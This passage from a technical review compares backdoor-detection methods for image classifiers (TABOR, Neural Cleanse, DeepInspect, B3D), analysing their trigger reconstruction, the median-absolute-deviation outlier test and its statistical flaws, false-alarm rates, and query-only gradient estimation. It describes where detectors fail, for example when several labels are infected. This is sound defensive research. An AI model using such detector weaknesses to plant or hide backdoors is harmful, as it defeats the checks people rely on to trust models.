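These averages count a candidate that missed the trigger completely as zero. They also correct a misprint in Neural Cleanse's F1 score for the 40×40 square at the top left, which appears as 0.616 although its precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.033 give 0.06. With that correction, TABOR scored higher than Neural Cleanse for 37 of the 40 models. The trigger's corner made much less difference than its shape, and its size had no consistent effect. On ImageNet, TABOR reconstructed the 60×60 and 80×80 squares better than the smaller and larger ones, while on GTSRB the best size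 depended on the corner.

The ImageNet results don't fit the third fault that Guo and colleagues had observed, patterns that extend too far beyond the trigger. Neural Cleanse's candidate for the 100×100 square at the top left lay entirely inside the square and covered only 4% of it. TABOR's candidates for the logos were also mostly in the right place and much too small. A backdoor can respond to a fragment of its trigger, and a search that penalises size will tend to stop at the fragment. On these models, the size penalty makes the reconstruction worse, even though it helps the infected label stand out.

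Guo and colleagues give the detection result for each model one of four marks. Full success means that the method flags only the target label, or clears a clean model. Success with errors means that it flags the target label along with some uninfected ones. The third mark is for flagging only the wrong labels, and the fourth is for missing the backdoor or raising a false alarm on a clean model.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in 14 of the 20 infected GTSRB models and 18 of the 20 infected ImageNet models. In one more GTSRB model, it flagged only wrong labels. TABOR is not marked as missing a backdoor or flagging only wrong labels in any model. These results support the claim that TABOR correctly determined whether every model had a backdoor, but not that it always singled out the infected label. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it often flagged uninfected labels as well. They consider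 this harmless because the target label is always among those flagged, and patching a few extra labels does not reduce accuracy.

The tests provide little evidence about false alarms because they included only two clean models. A method that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both one time in four. TABOR's detection results are also weak evidence of how well it reconstructs triggers. The candidate with an F1 score of 0.018 counts as a success, even though it barely overlaps the real trigger and is therefore incorrect by Guo and colleagues' definition.

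Smaller tests covered other attacks. Both methods detected a Trojaning backdoor in a face-recognition model, but reconstructed its more complex trigger less accurately. TABOR found both backdoors in a model that had two for different labels, but when two triggers led to the same label, both methods recovered only one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still lists this among the weaknesses of trigger inversion.

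### The 2020 version

A shorter and substantially different version followed at a conference in 2020. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the elastic net but dropped the penalties for scattered and blocking patterns. They also turned the fourth penalty into a separate step after the search. This step looks for a second mask $\hat{m}$ that keeps as little as possible of the stamped image while the model still returns the target label:

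$$\min_{\hat{m}}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta) \odot \hat{m})\big) + \lambda\, E(\hat{m})$$

The final trigger is $\hat{m} \odot \Delta$. Unlike the original penalty, this step directly rewards removing surplus pixels. The new version also compares labels with a different score and drops the assumption that the inspector sees only the model's probabilities.

Guo and colleagues tested this version on 20 infected models from each of five datasets. It flagged the target label in all 100, but it also flagged uninfected labels in 11 of them. Five of those 11 models were trained on GTSRB and four on ImageNet. It cleared all five clean models. Neural Cleanse did much better on the three added datasets than on GTSRB and ImageNet. For example, it fully succeeded on 16 of the 20 handwritten-digit models.

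Guo and colleagues also applied the new score to the candidates that Neural Cleanse had found. With this score, Neural Cleanse flagged the target label in 11 infected models instead of 5 on GTSRB, and in 15 instead of 2 on ImageNet. The complete TABOR method flagged it in 20 on each dataset. Most of the improvement on ImageNet therefore came from how TABOR compares candidates, while more of the improvement on GTSRB came from how it finds and trims them. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much each of the original penalties contributes, and left that experiment for future work.

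TABOR's mean F1 scores for reconstruction are 0.638 on GTSRB and 0.424 on ImageNet, the same as the averages of the 2019 results. A changed search should have produced at least slightly different masks, so these scores may come from the original method.

Guo and colleagues did not compare TABOR with DeepInspect, which they describe as having exactly the same objective and outlier test as Neural Cleanse. But DeepInspect differs from Neural Cleanse in some ways, such as having no mask.

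### An independent re-test

In 2021, Dong and colleagues used TABOR and Neural Cleanse as baselines for their own method, B3D. They trained 572 models on three datasets: GTSRB, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and ten categories of ImageNet. A quarter of the models were clean.

| Dataset | False alarms, Neural Cleanse | False alarms, TABOR | Missed backdoors, Neural Cleanse | Missed backdoors, TABOR | Accuracy, Neural Cleanse | Accuracy, TABOR |
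|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 2 of 150 | 5 of 150 | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 129 | 0 of 129 | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 150 | 9 of 150 | 96.0% | 95.0% |

TABOR and Neural Cleanse have almost identical accuracies. TABOR raised half as many false alarms but missed more backdoors, as one might expect from a search that rejects more candidates, though the numbers are too small to be sure. The perfect score on GTSRB includes some errors, because a model counts as correct even if the method also flags uninfected labels. TABOR did this in 53 of the 129 infected models, and Neural Cleanse in 49.

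Neural Cleanse missed most backdoors in the 2019 tests but found nearly all of them in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Smaller triggers probably explain part of the difference. Dong and colleagues used squares of 1×1 to 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 15×15 patterns on ImageNet, all smaller than the smallest triggers in the TABOR tests. When the planted trigger is smaller, its label stands out more clearly by trigger size alone, so Neural Cleanse has less need for extra penalties.

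But trigger size cannot explain all of Neural Cleanse's misses. In the 2019 tests, it missed a 6×6 white square at the bottom right of GTSRB images, although Wang and colleagues had found a 4×4 one in the same place. Guo and colleagues may have set up Neural Cleanse in a way that put it at a disadvantage. When Dong and colleagues used its official code, it caught all 43 GTSRB models with 2×2 triggers. It had missed triggers of that size in Chen and colleagues' test with reconstructed images, so those images may well have caused that failure.

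The network architecture is a less likely explanation. Dong and colleagues mainly used a ResNet-18, but they repeated the CIFAR-10 test with VGG-16, the architecture of the ImageNet models in the TABOR tests. With VGG-16, Neural Cleanse was 98.5% accurate and TABOR was 96.5% accurate.

The re-test may also underestimate TABOR. Dong and colleagues placed their triggers at random positions, which violates the assumption about corners, although such small triggers would rarely hide the object. They describe only one way of judging candidates, which uses the mask's L1 norm and also flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. If they applied this to TABOR too, they tested its search without its own score, and that score accounted for much of the improvement in the 2020 results.

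Dong and colleagues also had no official code for TABOR and built on an unofficial version. According to its documentation, this version only partially implements the method by Guo and colleagues and was written for GTSRB and one small network, so Dong and colleagues had to adapt it to the other datasets and architectures. Their results give no reason to prefer TABOR's search when the trigger is a small patch, but they don't show whether the complete method does better on the large squares and logos for which Guo and colleagues reported its greatest advantage.

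## How is a label judged anomalous, and when does the judgment go wrong?

After the search, the inspector has a candidate trigger for every label and a score for its size. A candidate of 20 pixels might be tiny for one model and typical for another, depending on the images, the network and how different the labels look. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, note that the range of Neural Cleanse's mask norms depends on image size, so a fixed limit would not suit every model.

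A clean model trained for the same task would show what trigger sizes to expect, but the inspector rarely has one. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) notes that anyone who did could use it instead of the suspect model. Without one, the inspector compares each label's trigger size with those of the same model's other labels. The labels share the network, the training and the search settings, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the label itself. The comparison works if most labels are clean and clean labels need triggers of similar size.

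### Median absolute deviation

Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR all measure how far a label's score lies from the median score, relative to the typical distance. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ with median $m$, the median absolute deviation (MAD) and the anomaly index of label $i$ are

$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j\, |s_j - m|, \qquad \text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - m|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

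The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which is 1/0.6745, gives the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

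Suppose a model has eleven labels whose candidate triggers have sizes 4, 17, 18, 19, 19.5, 20, 20.5, 21, 22, 23 and 24. The median is 20. The sorted distances from it are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 16, so the MAD is 2 and the scaled MAD is 2.97. The smallest trigger is 16 below the median, which gives its label an index of 5.4. No other label has an index above 1.4.

The mean and standard deviation would do worse here because the outlier affects both. The smallest trigger is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. If two more labels were infected, with triggers of 4.5 and 5 in place of 17 and 18, the smallest would be only 1.7 standard deviations below, and a cutoff of 2 would miss it. The median and the MAD would still be 20 and 2.

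Since a trigger cannot be smaller than zero, the anomaly index of a trigger smaller than the median cannot exceed the median divided by the scaled MAD. If the scaled MAD is more than half the median, even a trigger of size zero stays below a cutoff of 2. For this reason, it matters that trigger sizes for clean labels vary less with DeepInspect than with Neural Cleanse.

### DeepInspect's left-tail variant

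Trigger sizes have a lower limit but no comparable upper limit, so a few labels may need very large triggers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are asymmetric but cite later work that found the MAD usable for such data. Real Statistics' *Double MAD* recommends measuring the spread of skewed data separately below and above the median, so that a long tail on one side does not hide outliers on the other.

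Chen and colleagues adapt this idea to look only for abnormally small triggers. For each label whose score is below the median, they divide the score's distance from the median by a scaled MAD. They call this anomaly index the deviation factor and flag the label if it is above 2.

Their description doesn't make clear which labels determine the MAD. They compute the distances of the left group "from the group median", then multiply "the population deviation" by 1.4826. The population deviation could be the median distance in the left half of the scores or among all the labels. In the example with one infected label, both readings give an index of 5.4, because the left half (4, 17, 18, 19 and 19.5) also has a median distance of 2 from 20.

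With three infected labels, the result depends on which labels are used to compute the MAD. The values in the left half are now 4, 4.5, 5, 19 and 19.5, and their distances from the overall median of 20 are 16, 15.5, 15, 1 and 0.5. The median distance is 15, which gives a scaled MAD of 22.2. Even the smallest trigger then has an index of only 0.7, so none of the infected labels is flagged. If all eleven labels are used, the unscaled MAD stays at 2 and the three infected labels have indices between 5.1 and 5.4.

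The median distance in the left half is roughly the distance from the median to the lower quartile, so infecting about a quarter of the labels is enough to corrupt it. The interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the data, has the same weakness. Lancaster University's *An Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows this with the values 14, 17, 22, 27, 31, 185 and 236. The two large values raise the interquartile range to 168, while the MAD is only 10. The ordinary MAD withstands outliers in almost half the data, even if they are all on one side.

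DeepInspect also complicates the judgment by giving every trigger below the threshold $\tau$ a score of zero. With $\tau = 10$ in the original example, the smallest trigger scores 0 instead of 4, while the other scores fall by 10. The median becomes 10 and the index drops from 5.4 to 3.4. If $\tau$ were so high that most labels scored zero, the MAD would also be zero and the index would be undefined.

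### A backdoor with several target labels

Chen and colleagues tested backdoors with several target labels on a model that classifies the ten MNIST digits. They used a single trigger, a 4×4 square, for all the targets, and drew the target label for each triggered training image at random from a set of 3, 5 or 7 labels. They counted the backdoor as activated if the model predicted any label in the set, which happened for more than 98% of triggered inputs. DeepInspect detected the backdoors with 3 and 5 target labels but missed the one with 7, while Neural Cleanse missed all three. The researchers report similar results for traffic signs but don't give the figures.

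The miss when seven of the ten labels were targets would be expected if all seven had small triggers. They would be the majority, so the median trigger size would be that of an infected label, and the small triggers would look normal.

The detection with three targets suggests that the MAD comes from all the labels. With ten labels, the left half of the scores contains five, and if three of those are infected, their distances determine the median distance in that half. If the MAD came from that half alone, three triggers of about equal size would have deviation factors of about 0.7, as in the example, which is too low for detection.

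But neither version of the MAD explains the detection with five targets. If five infected labels had triggers of size 5 and five clean ones had triggers of size 20, the median would be 12.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. Every label would be 7.5 from the median and have an index of 0.7.

The target labels may not have been equally infected. Because the targets were random, the model had no fixed label to learn for a triggered image, and the success rate of over 98% does not show how often it predicted any particular label. A candidate trigger, however, has to make the model assign almost all images to one label. If the search found a small trigger for only one or two of the five targets, those labels would stand out with either version of the MAD. Chen and colleagues report deviation factors but not the trigger sizes of individual labels in these models, so the test does not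 show which version they used.

Neural Cleanse's failure to detect the backdoor with three targets is also odd, because it calculates its MAD from all the labels. In their tests, Wang and colleagues gave each infected label a separate trigger. They could detect up to 3 infected labels out of 10 for digits, 24 out of 65 in one face-recognition model and 375 out of 1,283 in another. With traffic signs, detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. Neural Cleanse did worse in Chen and colleagues' test, perhaps because of the random targets or because they ran it on reconstructed images.

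All of these limits are below half the labels, the share that the MAD can withstand in theory. Each additional infected label lowers the median and tends to increase the MAD, so the index can fall below 2 well before most labels are infected. In the traffic-sign models, the search still found a smaller trigger for every infected label than for any clean one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious inspector could examine the triggers by eye. Chen and colleagues propose changing the generator's loss to allow several target labels for the same triggered image, but leave this for future work.

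### What a cutoff of 2 means

Chen and colleagues state that a cutoff of 2 corresponds to a 5% significance level if the scores are normally distributed. About 4.6% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from the centre, counting both tails, but DeepInspect only flags labels in the left tail, which contains 2.3%. Their formula for the significance level also gives 2.3% at two standard deviations below the mean. A 5% level in one tail would require a cutoff of 1.64.

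These percentages apply to each label, whereas the inspector wants to know whether the whole model is infected. The more labels a clean model has, the more likely it is that at least one exceeds the cutoff by chance. In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues point out that with any constant cutoff this probability approaches 1 as the number of scores grows. They use a cutoff that grows with the number $N$ of clean scores:

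$$\theta = \Phi^{-1}\big((1-\beta)^{1/N}\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm for the whole model, usually 5%.

The first three columns of figures below are calculated for independent, normally distributed scores, with $N$ as the total number of labels. The last column shows the deviation factors that Chen and colleagues measured for their infected models.

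| Model | Clean labels flagged at cutoff 2 | Chance of a false alarm in a clean model | Cutoff for a 5% chance | Measured deviation factor when infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 labels | 0.2 | 21% | 2.57 | 3.59 |
| GTSRB, 43 labels | 1 | 63% | 3.04 | 3.15 |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 labels | 23 | almost 100% | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| VGGFace, 2,622 labels | 60 | almost 100% | 4.11 | 6.91 (square), 6.68 (watermark) |

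With the higher cutoffs, DeepInspect would still detect four of the five backdoors, although it would only barely detect the one in the traffic-sign model. It would narrowly miss the one in ResNet-18.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report no false positives, because every clean model in their tests had a deviation factor below 2. If the scores are normal and independent, a clean VGGFace model should have about 60 labels above the cutoff, and the chance of having none is about $e^{-60}$.

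The scores probably have a shorter left tail than a normal distribution. Suppose the trigger sizes were spread evenly between 10 and 30. The median would be 20, the MAD would be 5, and the smallest trigger would have an index of only 1.35. A cutoff of 2 would never cause a false alarm, however many labels the model had. But if DeepInspect avoids false alarms for this reason, its 5% significance level has no basis, and another model's scores may have a longer tail.

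The tail varied widely between models in Neural Cleanse. Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 23 clean labels in an infected face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, not far below the 29 that a normal distribution predicts. In one of the infected models with 2,622 labels, they wrongly flagged only one, while a normal distribution predicts 60.

Wang and colleagues write that a label with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. This confuses the probability that a clean label is not flagged with the probability that a flagged label is infected. A test that rarely flags clean labels can still be wrong about most of the labels it flags if there are thousands of clean ones. If scores are normally distributed and one of 2,622 labels is infected, only about one in 61 flagged labels would be infected. A single wrongly flagged label is enough for a clean model to be judged infected,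 though wrongly flagging extra labels does not change the verdict on an infected model.

### False alarms in practice

Chen and colleagues tested too few clean models to measure the false alarm rate. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) ran four variants of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean models that classify images into the ten categories of CIFAR-10. With a cutoff of 2, the variants raised false alarms on 4%, 16%, 24% and 28% of the models. If the labels' scores were normally distributed, the expected rate for ten labels would be 21%. The variant with the fewest false alarms required its triggers to work on only 50% of images, whereas the others required 80%.

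In *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, set to a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. It cleared 90% of the clean models for GTSRB and for Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, but only 60% (six of ten) for CIFAR-10. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, the probability of four or more false alarms in ten models would be about one in a thousand.

False alarms can also arise because images from two classes look alike, not just by chance. If a model already mistakes some cars for trucks, a small change to the images is enough to make it classify most cars as trucks. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for this by measuring how the share of misclassified images grows with the size of the change. They use this relationship to estimate how large a change would account for the mistakes the model already makes, then add that amount to the trigger size.

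Later detectors use different cutoffs:

- *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches for a trigger for each pair of a source and a target label. It uses a cutoff of 7 without the constant 1.4826, which is equivalent to 4.7 with it. This caught all the infected pairs except in an attack with many target labels and in attacks whose trigger warps the image.
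- *CLIP-Inspector* combines the success rate and the loss of each label's trigger into one score. It then applies a cutoff of 2, but measures the spread by the standard deviation. If a small labelled calibration set is available, it recommends choosing the cutoff from that instead.
- AEVA, the label-only method by Guo and colleagues, applies the MAD test to its own score, again assuming a normal distribution.

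### Models with few labels

The MAD test cannot work with only two labels. The median lies halfway between the two scores, so both labels are equally far from it and have an index of 0.67, whatever their trigger sizes. With three labels, the result depends heavily on chance. A clean model with trigger sizes of 17, 20 and 21 has a MAD of 1, so the label with the smallest trigger has an index of 2.02 and would count as infected.

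Even ten labels may be too few to estimate the normal range of scores accurately. *MM-BD* (2022), which scores labels without reconstructing a trigger, sets aside the most suspicious label and estimates that range from the rest. On CIFAR-10, this leaves nine scores, and the paper attributes a false-alarm rate above the intended 5% to inaccurate estimates. False alarms tended to be rarer on datasets with more labels, but some occurred on GTSRB, which has 43.

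One way to obtain more scores is to search for a trigger for every pair of a source and a target label. With ten labels, this gives 90 scores instead of 10. In their 2019 method, Xiang and colleagues use the reciprocal of each trigger's size, so that small triggers have large scores and are not squeezed against zero. In the example with one infected label, using reciprocals would raise the index of the smallest trigger from 5.4 to about 30. They then replace the MAD test with a different one:

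1. They set aside the nine largest of the 90 scores, because one target label can be part of at most nine infected pairs.
2. They fit a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the other 81 scores. The fit takes into account that these are the smallest scores, since it would otherwise underestimate the tail.
3. They compute the probability that the largest of 90 clean scores would be at least as large as the largest one observed. If $G$ is the probability that a single clean score is smaller than the observed maximum, this probability is $1 - G^{90}$.
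4. If the result is below 5%, they consider the model infected.

This test raised no false alarms on their 25 clean models, but in *UMD*, the same detector cleared only 70% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 20% on GTSRB. Pairs provide more scores, but they also make the search more likely to find a naturally small trigger, since each trigger only has to work on images from one label. When Xiang and colleagues applied a MAD test directly to all pairs, it flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models. *UMD* avoids most of these errors by first selecting a group of pairs whose triggers also work on one another. It then estimates the median and MAD from the remaining pairs, so that infected pairs do not distort the estimates. This method cleared 80% to 90% of clean models on each dataset.

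A different solution is to judge each label separately. In their 2022 paper, Xiang and colleagues find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify one image, then test it on other images of the same class. In a clean model, a change made for one image rarely works on another. In a backdoored model, the search tends to find a version of the trigger, which works on most images. For two random images of a class, let $P_{\text{MT}}$ be the probability that each image's change also works on the other, and $P_{\text{NT}}$ the probability that neither does. The average chance that a change carries over from one image to another is

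$$\text{ET} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{MT}} - P_{\text{NT}})$$

This value is above one half exactly when mutual success is more common than mutual failure. In a model with two labels, a value above one half for images of one label means the other label is infected. The same cutoff applies to every dataset, but it relies on the observation that changes rarely carry over from one image to another in clean models.

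*CSO-LLM* (2026) combines the two approaches for language models. With enough labels, it estimates the distribution of clean scores from all labels except the most suspicious one, then computes a probability for the maximum score. With too few, it compares the maximum with a fixed threshold.

### TABOR's score

Guo and colleagues keep the MAD test in TABOR but replace the score, because they found that the mask's L1 norm hardly distinguished real triggers from false ones. Their score also takes into account how scattered the candidate is and how well it works. For an image of $d \times d$ pixels, the score is

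$$A = \log\frac{\lVert F \rVert_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)} - \log\big(a_{\text{stamp}}\, a_{\text{crop}}\, a_{\text{key}}\big)$$

The array $F$ is 1 wherever the candidate trigger, $m \odot \Delta$, has a positive value, and 0 elsewhere. A low score is suspicious. The score combines five quantities:

- $\lVert F \rVert_1 / d^2$ is the share of the image that the trigger covers.
- $s(F)$ is the measure of scatter from TABOR's second penalty, which counts the borders between covered and uncovered pixels. Dividing it by $d(d-1)$ makes it comparable between image sizes.
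- $a_{\text{stamp}}$ is the share of clean images that the model assigns to the target label once they are stamped.
- $a_{\text{crop}}$ is the model's accuracy after the inspector cuts the trigger out of the stamped images, as for the third penalty.
- $a_{\text{key}}$ is the model's accuracy when it sees only the important pixels of the stamped images, which should be the trigger.

Guo and colleagues don't give a worked example, so this one assumes a 32×32 image, natural logarithms and a value of 1 for all three accuracies. An 8×8 square in a corner covers 64 of 1,024 pixels and has 16 borders, so it scores $\log(64/1024) + \log(16/992) \approx -6.9$. Sixty-four isolated pixels away from the edges cover the same area but have 256 borders and score about −4.1. An 8×8 square in the middle of the image has 32 borders and scores about −6.2, so the formula slightly favours corners, where Guo and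 colleagues expect triggers to be.

Because the score adds logarithms, halving one of the accuracies raises it by 0.69, as does doubling the area or the number of borders, whatever their starting values. Logarithms also remove the floor at zero that limits the index of a small trigger. In the example with eleven labels, taking the logarithm of the sizes would raise the smallest trigger's index from 5.4 to 11.4, even without the other terms. This may explain some of the improvement over the L1 norm.

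Under the definition of $F$, every pixel with a positive value counts fully, however faint, so faint pixels left over from the search can make a compact trigger look large. A trigger made up entirely of pixels with zero or negative values has a measured size of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. This could affect a black square, depending on how the model represents black.

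## Can this inspection be done with the model's outputs alone?

A customer who uses a model through an online service's API can send it inputs and read its answers, but cannot look inside it. Chen and colleagues write that a third party could run DeepInspect with only this access. Guo and colleagues say that TABOR's user sees the model's probabilities and knows nothing about its weights, so the method should still work when privacy or patent rules keep the model closed.

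But as published, neither method works from outputs alone, because both improve their candidate triggers by gradient descent, and a service that returns probabilities doesn't return gradients. Later methods need only the outputs, and on small triggers they detect backdoors about as accurately as methods that use gradients.

### Where the gradients enter

DeepInspect needs gradients to generate its substitute images. It uses model inversion, which reduces $1 - f(x; t)$ by gradient descent and so requires the gradient of the probability of label $t$ with respect to every pixel. Software normally computes this gradient by backpropagation, which uses the weights of every layer. The program must therefore have access to the weights, even if no person looks at them.

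DeepInspect needs gradients again to train the generator. If $w$ stands for the generator's weights and $x' = x + G(z,t)$ for the altered image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial f} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial G}{\partial w}$$

The inspector can compute the left-hand factor from the model's probabilities and the right-hand factor from the generator, which the inspector owns. The middle factor is how the model's output changes with each input pixel, and it comes from backpropagation through the inspected model. This factor remains even if the model's weights are kept fixed during training.

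In TABOR, the penalties for large and scattered triggers depend only on the mask and the pattern, so the inspector can differentiate them without the model. The classification loss and the two remaining penalties contain the model, $f$, so their gradients depend on it. Guo and colleagues use these gradients in the search, because they minimise the whole sum with Adam, a form of gradient descent. The inspector can carry out the steps around the search using only the model's outputs. For example, adjusting the six weights only requires measuring how often a candidate trigger succeeds.

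### The dispute over the word "black-box"

Chen and colleagues call DeepInspect the first black-box method for detecting backdoors. Dong and colleagues object that its "black-box" setting removes only the need for clean images and still requires the model's gradients. Guo, Li and Liu, who developed AEVA, also write that DeepInspect is not strictly black-box, because it needs the model's parameters to train its generator. Popovic and colleagues likewise define black-box access as being able to run the model on any input but not to differentiate it. *CLIP-Inspector* describes its gradient-based search as needing white-box access, although the search leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

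Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection and argue that recovering a trigger "does not need any information about model internals". Nobody has to read a weight or record a neuron's activity, and a vendor could offer a service that returned gradients with respect to the input while keeping the weights secret. But the same argument would make Neural Cleanse black-box, since it also changes only the trigger and treats the model as a function to differentiate. Chen and colleagues nevertheless criticise Neural Cleanse for requiring white-box access.

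A better defence is that an inspector could estimate the gradients from queries. If $e_i$ is an image that is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h\,e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

This takes one query for every value in the image plus one for the unchanged image. A handwritten digit would need 785 queries and a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels would need 150,529, for one image at one step of the search. The inspector could replace the middle factor above with the estimate and train the generator as before. Estimates that change all the pixels at once in random directions need fewer queries.

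The probabilities therefore contain enough information for a search like DeepInspect's. But Chen and colleagues describe ordinary gradient descent and report no experiment with estimated gradients. Estimated gradients would be noisy, and the generator was already unstable to train on large images. The reported accuracy is thus weak evidence of how well DeepInspect would work through an online service.

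### B3D: estimating the gradient from probabilities

B3D, by Dong and colleagues, minimises the same objective as Neural Cleanse but uses a different method. The objective $F(m, p)$ is the classification loss plus the size penalty for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$. An inspector who sees the probability of every label can compute $F$ for any trigger by stamping it on clean images and querying the model. These queries give the value of $F$ but not its gradient.

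B3D obtains a slope by searching over a probability distribution of triggers. For each pixel $i$, the mask is the result of a weighted coin toss (a Bernoulli distribution), which covers the pixel with probability $q_i$. The pattern's colours come from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread $\sigma$:

$$m_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i), \quad q_i = g(\theta_i), \qquad p = g(\theta_p + \sigma \varepsilon), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, I)$$

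The function $g(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh u + 1)$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The search adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the average loss $J = \mathbb{E}[F]$ over triggers drawn from these distributions. Write $\pi(m)$ for the probability of drawing the mask $m$. With the pattern held fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_m F(m)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(m)\big]$$

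The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Nothing here differentiates $F$, so nothing differentiates the model. All that remains is the derivative of $\log \pi$, which the inspector knows exactly. For one pixel,

$$\log \pi = m_i \log q_i + (1 - m_i)\log(1 - q_i)$$

Its derivative with respect to $q_i$ is $(m_i - q_i)/(q_i(1-q_i))$, and the derivative of $q_i$ with respect to $\theta_i$ is $2q_i(1-q_i)$. Their product is $2(m_i - q_i)$. Averaging over $k$ randomly drawn masks gives the estimate

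$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F\big(m^{(j)}, g(\theta_p)\big) \cdot 2\big(m^{(j)}_i - q_i\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has an even chance of being in the mask, and the average loss is 1 when the mask covers it and 3 when it doesn't. Covered samples contribute $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$ and uncovered ones $3 \cdot 2 \cdot (-0.5) = -3$, so the gradient for $\theta_i$ is their average, −1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises $\theta_i$ and makes the mask more likely to cover the pixel.

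The same reasoning gives an estimate for the pattern:

$$\nabla_{\theta_p} J \approx \frac{1}{k\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F\big(g(\theta_m),\, g(\theta_p + \sigma\varepsilon_j)\big)\, \varepsilon_j$$

A random colour change that raises the loss pushes the pattern away from that change, and one that lowers the loss gets less weight. Each formula holds the other half of the trigger at a typical value instead of averaging over it, which saves queries. Dong and colleagues drew 50 samples for each estimate and found similar results with 20 to 100. They then passed the estimates to Adam, the optimiser TABOR also uses. TABOR needs white-box access only to compute the gradients it passes to Adam.

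B3D is modelled on natural evolution strategies, which also search over distributions but rescale the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that measures how sensitive the distribution is to its parameters. Dong and colleagues omit the rescaling. For the mask, the matrix entries are $4q_i(1-q_i)$, which approach zero as the search settles on whether to include a pixel, so dividing by them would make the search unstable at that point.

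### B3D without clean images

An inspector without clean images can use a version called B3D-SS, which makes its own. It starts from random images and changes each one until the model assigns it to a chosen label, using the same kind of estimated gradient:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{k\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(c, f(x + \delta_j)\big)\, \delta_j$$

Here $\delta_j$ is random noise, $c$ is the chosen label and $\eta$ sets the step size. This is model inversion with queries instead of gradients, so it does the same job as DeepInspect's first step without access to the model's internals.

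The images must be spread evenly over the labels. If the model already assigned most of them to one label, a tiny trigger would move the rest there too, and that label would look infected. Dong and colleagues made 100 images per label, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 4,300 for GTSRB.

Random starting images did not work for ImageNet, where each image has far more pixels. Dong and colleagues instead used pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs. BigGAN was trained on real photographs, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that B3D-SS can inspect such a model without relying on real photographs, even indirectly.

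### How accurate B3D is

Dong and colleagues tested both versions on the 572 models on which they also ran Neural Cleanse and TABOR:

| Dataset and images used | False alarms | Missed backdoors | Target label flagged along with others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 2 of 50 | 3 of 150 | 17 of 150 | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 3 of 50 | 2 of 150 | 19 of 150 | 97.5% |
| GTSRB, clean | 0 of 43 | 0 of 129 | 58 of 129 | 100% |
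| GTSRB, synthetic | 0 of 43 | 0 of 129 | 59 of 129 | 100% |
| ImageNet, clean | 0 of 50 | 8 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 1 of 50 | 8 of 150 | 7 of 150 | 95.5% |

These accuracies match or exceed those of the two gradient-based methods, except on ImageNet, where Neural Cleanse beat the synthetic version by half a percentage point. But the measure is lenient, since the perfect score on GTSRB includes 58 infected models in which B3D also flagged uninfected labels.

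B3D can do better than Neural Cleanse despite having less information, and Dong and colleagues credit its all-or-nothing mask. In one clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse raised a false alarm because it found a faint, widespread mask for one label with a norm of only 20.5, while the norms for the other nine labels ranged from 30.1 to 44.8. B3D's coin tosses push each pixel towards fully covered or fully uncovered, which makes such masks less likely.

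The advantage disappeared when Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the VGG-16 architecture. Neural Cleanse and B3D each raised one false alarm in 50 clean models, and B3D's accuracy of 97.0% was slightly lower than that of Neural Cleanse. Even this figure overstates B3D's performance. In four infected models, B3D flagged only uninfected labels, but the accuracy counts these cases as correct because B3D still judged the models to be infected.

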